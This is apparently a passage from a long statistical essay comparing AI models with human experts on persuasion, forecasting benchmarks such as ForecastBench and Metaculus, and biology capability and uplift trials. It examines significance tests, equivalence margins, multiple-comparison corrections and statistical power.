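The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one, and participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, so the limits made the AI less persuasive. But the limits changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains the difference. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and groups that made more claims were more persuasive. Their explanation is plausible, but participants also felt less understood by the restricted AI and enjoyed the conversation less,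 and the experiment didn't randomly vary the number of claims alone.

The tie also doesn't show that people and AI are equally good at choosing what to say in 51 words. The AI was instructed to provide plenty of information, a strategy that earlier research had tested without such limits. A strategy designed for short messages might have beaten the debaters. The tie doesn't make the original lead unfair, either. *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitive debater, observes that the verdict depends on what counts as a fair comparison. A campaign choosing between chatbots and volunteers would have no reason to slow the chatbots down, so the unrestricted result is the relevant one for that decision. The restricted result may better predict a spoken debate, where nobody can deliver 294 words in an instant, although neither experiment tested speech.

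### Ten policies and paid attention

AI's lead over all the human groups in the first two experiments ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policy statements, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points between statements. Treating the ten as a random sample would widen the interval for the lead over the uncoached debaters to about 2.3 to 6.9 points, still above zero. The debaters chose the statements, so they were not a random sample, but this selection should have favoured the humans. All ten concerned British policy, so the result may not carry over to moral convictions or personal decisions.

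The size of the AI's lead also depends on participants' initial views. It was 8.7 points for participants whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, who had less room to move. A population with different starting views would therefore give a different average lead, even with the same AI and persuaders.

All participants were paid volunteers from an online platform, and the attitude conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a US campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its chatbots. If AI moved those voters by 13 points, roughly its average effect in the attitude experiments,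 the average effect across everyone targeted would be about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also argues that Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections and still did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence because many other things affect elections and polling errors.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts the experimental results but doubts that giving away part of a £1 bonus predicts larger donations. Linch's best guess is that AI is still worse than the typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and attracting attention. This is compatible with the experiments, which tested single conversations with people who had already agreed to take part.

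The attitude experiments also measured opinions only before and immediately after the conversation. Linch cites an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, but that experiment had no human persuaders. The effect of AI's long, fact-filled conversations might fade faster or more slowly than the effect of conversations with humans, so researchers need to follow both groups to know whether AI's lead lasts.

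## Forecasting: models that cannot be told apart from the best humans

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of predicting world events unusually well. In early July 2026, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claimed that AI systems had become superforecasters too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest in which AI systems predict future events, responded within weeks. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it said that several systems had become "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters in accuracy.

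Forecasting contests have an advantage over most tests of AI because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so a model can't have memorised them. Tests on past events lack this advantage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed "expert-level forecasting", but the forecasting platform Metaculus noted in a review that the system narrowly beat superforecasters on questions with known answers, which can leak through web searches. The system's live test had only 64 questions, too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market.

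The drawback of using real future events is that answers arrive weeks or months after the forecasts. While researchers wait, developers release new models and the human forecasts become outdated.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters on ForecastBench answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

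Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.20. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score 0.64 on such a question when the event doesn't happen, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

ForecastBench reports its results as a Brier Index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one who correctly predicts every outcome with certainty scores 100. Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

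The human baseline is the median superforecaster forecast on each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that 39 superforecasters took part, once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had been resolved, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question. ("Dominus" is a pseudonym, but the code behind the analysis is public.)

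### Four p-values and no margin

The leading AI system in July, from a company called Cassi, combined forecasts from several models. The Forecasting Research Institute gives it a p-value of 0.41. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind entry had 0.14. These p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only whether the superforecasters were better.

Under a normal approximation, Cassi's system was about 0.2 standard errors behind the superforecasters, and the other three were about one standard error behind. For a system one standard error behind, the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about one standard error ahead to about three behind. A p-value alone doesn't give the size of the standard error, so we can't tell from it whether a gap of three standard errors is trivial or large.

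The statement also gives no margin. The institute inferred parity from the lack of a significant difference, as Microsoft's translation researchers did in 2018, although the word "likely" makes its claim more cautious. The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also cautioned that the results could shift as more questions resolved. Many intervals overlapped substantially, which the institute thought fitted parity better than an AI lead.

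Two findings in the same post sound more impressive. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no model had done before, and the institute considers these questions the better test of human-like judgement. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and updates after about ten days, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April. The institute, however, cites a stability analysis that it says suggests the early results are robust.

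### Human forecasts from a single day in 2024

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, businesses and charities, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity statement, mainly objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of people from 2024. Those people also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers.

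A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made nearly the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Both complaints are reasonable, because the median of people working separately is a stronger baseline than a typical superforecaster and probably a weaker one than a superforecasting team. The reader's complaint applies less to Cassi's entry than to a single model, because that entry is also a kind of crowd.

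Another objection is that the people and the AI systems answered different questions, so raw scores would be misleading because one set might be easier. For market questions, ForecastBench corrects for this by subtracting the market's Brier score. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, which means they beat the market.

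This adjustment seems to work reasonably well. In the institute's simulations, described by Dominus, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment could still favour one side if beating the market is easier on some kinds of question, and Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions only changed their lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

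The more serious cost of using different questions is the loss of pairing. Dominus gives 95% intervals for each side's lead over the market:

| | Lead over the market | 95% interval | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.0086 |
| Cassi's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.0089 |

Cassi's system is 0.0047 ahead of the superforecasters. Without shared questions, the squared standard errors add, so the difference has a standard error of 0.0124. The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or about 0.035, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. A system with the same standard error that only equalled the market would have trailed the superforecasters by 1.4 standard errors, so it too would have been "statistically indistinguishable" from them on these questions.

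Waiting for more AI forecasts to resolve can't solve this problem, because the 57 human questions would leave a standard error of 0.0086 and a minimum detectable difference of 0.024 even if Cassi's lead were known exactly.

Old human forecasts can also mislead in ways that a standard error doesn't capture. People may have improved since 2024, partly because they now use AI themselves. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters had no preparation for the dataset questions, while AI developers have since been able to study the question types and tune their systems to them.

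The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast. To convert an adjusted score into an index, ForecastBench adds back the market's average error over all questions, which rose by 37% over those months as harder questions resolved. With an average of 0.0769 and an adjusted score of −0.0173, the superforecasters' index is $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{0.0769 - 0.0173})$, or 75.6. Because the drop reflects the higher average rather than a decline in human skill, a new model's August index can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' April index.

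The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. By early December it had apparently published neither the results nor a reply to Good Judgment. A new round would remove the two-year delay and, if the AI systems answered the same questions on the same day, restore the pairing. Good Judgment expects it only to "reset the clock" unless people can also work in teams and update their forecasts.

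### Market prices in the prompt

ForecastBench gives entrants a market price for each market question, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A model can therefore score well without forecasting if it copies an accurate price.

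Models score much higher when they are given the market price. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, and about three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than that.

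Copying market prices can't explain why Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. Its index was 76.6, while a system that fetched the latest price on the day would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen a price for every market question, and some mentioned it in their explanations. The comparison is therefore fair in this respect, but it measures how much each side improves on a price that is already fairly accurate, which is narrower than forecasting from scratch. The superforecasters reduced the market's error by about 17%.

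Good Judgment argues that superforecasters, unlike AI, can tell when the market is wrong. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, in which an AI system only matched the market. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered at most about 14 decisions, most of which were probably easy to predict.

The company's newer evidence has the same weakness. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. Iowa alone accounts for about 40% of the difference. The superforecasters gave the Democrat there a 52% chance, Polymarket gave 43%, and the Democrat won. They were also more confident than Polymarket about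 the winning Democrats in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. Election results in different states tend to move together, so slightly more optimism about Democrats could have produced much of this lead.

### 527 entries against one price

With enough entries, some will look excellent by luck, but neither of Good Judgment's posts about ForecastBench discusses the number of entries. Dominus tested every entry with at least 50 resolved market questions, 527 in all, against the market price. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction that limited the false discovery rate to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

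The correction barely affected the "worse" results, since the limit for the 442nd smallest of the 527 p-values is 0.042, but it was much stricter for results that beat the market. If only one entry had beaten the market, it would have needed a p-value of about 0.0001. The best result, from Cassi's system, had a p-value of 0.004, which would have passed only if more than 40 entries had done that well.

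Without a correction for multiple comparisons, two entries had intervals entirely on the better side of the market: Cassi's system and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Dominus shows that luck alone would produce about this many. Some 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, about 2.5%, or roughly two, would still have had such an interval.

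The 527 tests are not independent, because entrants share questions and often use the same underlying models, so the effective number of tests is smaller. But even with only 13 independent tests, a p-value of 0.004 would miss the Bonferroni threshold.

Dominus nevertheless argues that these two results can fairly be read without the correction, because other people had already singled them out. The Forecasting Research Institute had named Cassi's system in July, and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters. The principle is sound, because an entry named before the data are collected has only one chance of doing well by luck, however many other entries exist, whereas searching 527 entries and reporting the best allows 527 chances of a lucky result.

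The principle fits the superforecasters well, because they were the benchmark's human baseline from the beginning, before anyone knew how their questions would turn out. It fits Cassi's system less well. The institute, rather than Dominus, singled it out because it ranked highly on the leaderboard, and many of the forecasts behind that ranking were presumably still in the data that Dominus analysed in August. Cassi's system would count as named in advance only on questions that resolved after the July post.

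The superforecasters' lead over the market is therefore the better supported of the two, even though it is smaller and has a larger p-value. The evidence for it still isn't strong, because its interval begins just above zero and it is based on 57 questions from one day.

### The same questions for both sides

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. In each round, AI entrants, called "bots", answer a set of questions, and a team of "Pros", forecasters Metaculus selects for their records on its platform, answers some of the same ones. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round that ran from January to April 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 scored questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

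Before its first round ended, Metaculus (2024) also proposed a rule for choosing a single bot team to compare with the Pros, so that the main result would rest on one test rather than a separate test for each of the many entries. In the spring round, Metaculus ranked 173 bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and formed the team from the best ten. Luck on those questions may have helped some bots qualify, but it could not carry over into the comparison with the Pros.

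For each question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 80% and the bots gave it 76%, the score is about −5. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
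| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval beside it is calculated from the published p-value of 0.935.

The measured gap between the bots and the Pros did not narrow steadily. It seemed to widen in early 2025, but the intervals are wide enough that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four of the early rounds. Metaculus also added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, after using only yes-or-no questions in 2024, and the Pros tended to have a larger lead on the new types.

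The score rose by 18.8 points after mid-2025, which is about four times the standard error of the change and too large to attribute to chance. The mix of questions doesn't explain the improvement either, because the score on yes-or-no questions alone rose from −14.8 to −2.5. Good Judgment was relying on year-old results when it wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every round by a large margin. Metaculus did not publish the spring result until September.

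### Does the spring result show parity?

Metaculus reports that the Pros won by a narrow margin that was not statistically significant, and warns that the result "should not be confused with a tie". A parity test can also show which gaps the data rule out.

The 95% interval extends 3.62 points to either side of −1.25. Dividing by 1.98, the multiplier for 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82 points. A parity test uses the 90% interval, because it checks each side of the margin at the 5% level. Here that interval is

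$$-1.25 \pm 1.66 \times 1.82, \quad \text{or about } -4.3 \text{ to } 1.8.$$

The interval lies within a margin of 5 points but not 3, so the spring round supports the claim that the two teams differed by less than 5 points. A 5-point gap is like that between probabilities of 80% and 76% on the right answer. The round does not rule out a gap of 3 or 4 points in the Pros' favour.

Metaculus had not set a margin beforehand, which weakens the conclusion. The right margin depends on how people use the forecasts. A hedge fund that makes thousands of bets a year might care about a gap of 1 point, while a charity deciding where to store emergency supplies might not notice a gap of 5 points.

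To find out whether the Pros are really 1.25 points better would take far more questions. The standard error of 1.82 implies that scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of $1.82 \times \sqrt{99}$, or about 18 points. For 80% power, the number of questions is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 18.15}{1.25}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}650,$$

or nearly 17 rounds of the spring contest. With 99 questions, the power to detect a gap of that size was only about 10%. A parity test needs fewer questions if the margin is wider than the gap that researchers want to detect. With a margin of 3 points, about 310 questions would give 80% power if the teams were exactly equal, but about 670 would be necessary if the bots were really 1.25 points behind.

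The summer result is closer to zero but is weaker evidence of parity. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 90% interval runs from roughly −5.5 to 5, which does not fit within a margin of 5 points. Averaging the two rounds, with more weight on the more precise spring result, gives −1.0, with a 90% interval from about −3.6 to 1.6. That interval still does not fit within a margin of 3 points, and the bots differed between rounds.

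The result also depends on the measure. In the spring round the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of 99. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, so the Pros would have been significantly better on a test that counted only wins. The average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were larger. The average is the better measure of overall accuracy because it reflects how badly a forecaster misses, and Metaculus had used it in earlier rounds. But the two teams clearly did not forecast alike. The bots were ahead by 3.5 points on numeric questions and behind on the other types, though these subgroups are small and Metaculus advises readers not to give them much weight.

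### Teams of ten and individual forecasters

All of these scores compare one team of ten with another. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The Pros had three days per question, compared with an hour and a half for the bots. The Pros could also read and discuss each other's forecasts, which partly provided the teamwork that Good Judgment found missing from ForecastBench.

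Individual rankings favoured people more strongly. In the spring round, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and two bots finished above the remaining Pro. By the summer, according to Wilson, only four Pros finished above every bot, and the top ten contained six Pros and four bots. The rankings are noisy, and they penalise bots that miss questions because Metaculus ranks forecasters by total score. One bot that answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions finished 15th, although its average of 23.2 points was higher than those of six Pros. Skipping questions may have raised its average.

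Combining forecasts seems to help the bots, up to a point. The best spring bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Bots can therefore be roughly level with the Pros or well behind them, depending on which ones a user combines. For an organisation that plans to rely on one bot, that bot's own results are more relevant than the team's.

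Bots' successes in open tournaments are harder to interpret. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. He compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots equal the best humans. But he believes AI is now close to top human performance, though a year earlier he thought it was not.

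The intervals in the Metaculus series treat the ten Pros as fixed, so they cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The Pros' individual averages in the spring round ranged from 18.6 to 25.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If they were a random sample of such forecasters, the choice of ten people would add a standard error of roughly $1.9/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.6 points. That is small beside the 1.82 points from the questions, so adding questions is a higher priority here than adding people, unlike in the medical comparisons. With 1,650 questions, however, the questions would contribute only about 0.45 points, and the choice of people would matter more. A model that trailed these ten Pros by 1.25 points could then be nearly level with another ten, or trail them by twice as much.

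## Biology: what a non-significant result says about danger

Developers usually hope that their model will beat people, but in dangerous biology they hope that it won't help anyone, so they welcome a study that finds no significant difference. In 2018, Microsoft's translation researchers mistook such a result for proof of parity. In biology, readers have made the same mistake, with worse consequences, by taking a non-significant result as proof of safety.

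The evidence comes from two kinds of study. In one, a model and human experts take the same test. In the other, called an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some people access to a model and compare their work with that of people without it. A model can outscore every expert on a test and still be of little use to a beginner who has to do the work by hand.

### Specialists answering questions in their own field

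The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. It has 322 questions, according to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones, and experts averaged 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

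All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between a model and an expert look larger. An expert who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 22% of the time ($0.74^5$). A model that judges each statement correctly about 88% of the time would score 53%.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Experts usually answered only some of the questions. Matching questions to experts raises the human baseline, because a virologist would presumably do worse on unfamiliar viruses. The experts' 22% is therefore roughly what a virology department would score if it gave each question to one suitable member. Beating that score is a stronger result than beating a typical virologist on all of virology.

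With matching, each expert may answer few questions, which makes individual scores noisy. If every expert had a true score of 22% and answered 20 questions, about one in 20 would, by luck, beat a single run of a model with a true score of 44%. So the 6% of experts who beat o3 may not have been better than it. On another SecureBio test, the only expert who outscored a later model had answered just two questions in the relevant field.

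That later model was a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026. It scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. SecureBio gives an uncertainty of ±0.3 points. This presumably reflects only differences between repeated runs, since the choice of 322 questions could add a standard error of up to 2.8 points.

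The lead of about 30 points is still secure. For a model to beat 94% of a group, the group must have at least 16 people. Even with only 16 experts and a standard deviation of 15 points between their scores, the 95% interval for the lead would run from about 20 to 40 points. Beating every expert tested is weaker evidence that the model would beat all experts. A model would have to beat 59 out of 59 to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 20 such experts could do better.

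Scores also depend on the version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) counts 279 questions in the full benchmark but uses only the 107 that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. A score on that subset is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) provided some of the first evidence on whether a model helps its users. The trial included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

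Everyone worked through five written research tasks. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and the researchers also recorded the time taken and how hard participants found each task. On the 10-point scales, the groups with GPT-4 had these average gains:

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.88 | +0.82 |
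| Students | +0.25 | +0.41 |

The researchers ran a separate one-sided test for each outcome, task and group. Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. No difference was significant after the correction. But the researchers noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that, with no correction.

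If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error was at most about 0.52, and the 95% interval was at its widest −0.2 to 1.9 points. The true gain could then have been zero or nearly two points out of ten. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Testing that claim requires comparing the upper end of the interval with the smallest gain that would be dangerous, but OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how large that was.

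Some readers went further. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, although its text noted that the study was too small to detect small effects. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought even OpenAI's wording might overstate the results.

A larger trial would have been more informative, but every participant learned something about creating biological threats, so OpenAI wanted to involve as few people as possible.

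### Did the correction hide a warning?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction had hidden a result that should have worried people. In his view, Bonferroni corrections are for researchers who run many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. He thought OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that a single test would have answered it.

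The case for correcting is that 50 uncorrected tests at the usual threshold would raise an alarm about almost any model. If the tests were independent and GPT-4 made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result would be 92%. Alarms that frequent would be useless even to someone who cares much more about missing a danger than about a false alarm.

To compare the options, suppose GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by half a standard deviation on every task and changed nothing else. Suppose also that one person's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3. With 25 people on each side, the error rates are roughly as follows:

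| Analysis | False alarm if GPT-4 makes no difference | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One test of experts' average accuracy | 5% | 84% |
| 10 accuracy tests, Bonferroni | At most 5% | 55% |
| 50 tests, Bonferroni | At most 5% | 30% |
| 50 tests, no correction | 92% if independent | Nearly 100% |

The stricter threshold prevents false alarms but causes many more misses. With 50 corrected tests, the trial would miss this gain about 70% of the time, compared with 16% for the single test. Both analyses keep false alarms to 5%, so the single test is better for this purpose. It misses the gain less often because averaging five tasks removes much of the noise in each one. Controlling the false discovery rate instead, as in the analysis of forecasting entries, would still divide one question among many tests.

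Marcus is therefore right that the correction suited the main question badly. OpenAI wrote that missing a danger might be far worse than a false alarm, and that standard methods mainly guard against false alarms. But the single test controls false alarms only if the researchers choose it before seeing the data. Total accuracy for experts was one of ten possible totals (five outcomes in two groups), and a total picked afterwards would need a p-value below 0.005. Accuracy was the natural choice, but registering the plan in advance would have removed any doubt about when it was chosen.

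Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker than it looks. On each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10. Marcus compares this to five coin tosses, which gives a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more capable people, it would tend to lead on every task. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, it would lead on all five by chance about 10% of the time.

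Marcus also notes that on one task four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it. This fourfold difference is based on only five people who reached the score. An exact one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.17, and an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33.

The trial gave moderate evidence that GPT-4 helped experts a little on written tasks. This was not grounds for reassurance, but it also did not show that GPT-4 made an attack much easier. Marcus proposed a larger group of experts and one preregistered test, which would have been a good next step.

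### Nine successes among 153 people

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory tested beginners instead. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five harmless tasks that modelled parts of a more worrying procedure. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the safety filters off.

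Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, which was the share of people who completed three core tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
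| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

For the main outcome, the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant among all participants.

The only significant difference in success rates was for cell culture, one of the core tasks, among the 128 people who attended regularly. Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across tasks, arguing that each measured a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes would have set the threshold at 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant. The analysis also excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. Still, cell culture is where the models seem most likely to have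 helped, and people with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild starting assumptions to give probabilities for the size of an effect. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical similar task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered test. Even so, the result is a poor basis for declaring the AI models harmless.

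They also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people with models than without had completed the step. This resembles Marcus's five coins, since anyone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones. A separate analysis, based on how far each person got, allowed for this and estimated the probability of a benefit at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

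### When almost everyone fails

The main comparison had only nine successes in total, so it could hardly have been informative. This is a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that most people fail with or without help, and the study can't measure whether the help brought them closer to success.

The researchers expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power with 75 people per group. The actual rates were far lower, even though the researchers had lowered the pass mark for one core task before learning who was in which group. Because five people in the internet group succeeded, the model group would have needed 13 successes, a rate of 17%, for a significant result. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

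If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with a model, and $\bar p$ is their average, a two-sided test with 80% power needs

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people in each group. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the numerator is about 1.09 and the denominator is 0.0025, so each group needs about 435 people. The same doubling is much easier to detect when success is more common:

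| Success without a model | Success with a model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which would lower the 435 to about 340. But their test was also an exact test, which is more conservative when successes are rare, and that would raise the number again.

Cost is also an obstacle. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 870 people would cost nearly $11 million, though the true figure would be lower because much of the cost is fixed.

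Researchers can avoid some of the floor effect by choosing easier tasks, allowing more time or measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. But a measure of partial progress would make a model look dangerous even if it helped people start a procedure without helping any of them finish it.

### What the trial rules out

The difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −10 to 7. For these people, tasks and models, the trial therefore rules out the 21.6-point rise that its planners had assumed. It also rules out a 15-point rise, METR's example of a result that would have implications for policy. It does not rule out a rise from 5% to 10%.

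Whether that is reassuring depends on how large a rise would matter. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts of the trial by 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Before the results, the median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. The second figure was far too high, so people did learn something from the trial. Among the 65 who answered a follow-up survey, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

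The forecasters also described a worrying result. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, their median estimate of that risk would rise to 0.7%. The 2025 trial gives good evidence against a fivefold effect like this, because its interval for the ratio ends at 2.62. The fivefold margin is rough because it comes from opinions about a risk that is very hard to estimate, but testing against it is more useful than asking whether the effect is exactly zero.

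The result applies to beginners working alone for eight weeks, with materials and equipment supplied. Trained biologists might gain more, because they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, but the experts also had the version of GPT-4 without refusals. Practice with the models could matter as well. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, which might have helped them diagnose problems, but those who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture.

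### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues published in the same month as Hong and colleagues and found much larger gains on tasks that people could do at a computer. Their 57 novices attempted eight sets of tasks, and those with models did better on seven. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%.

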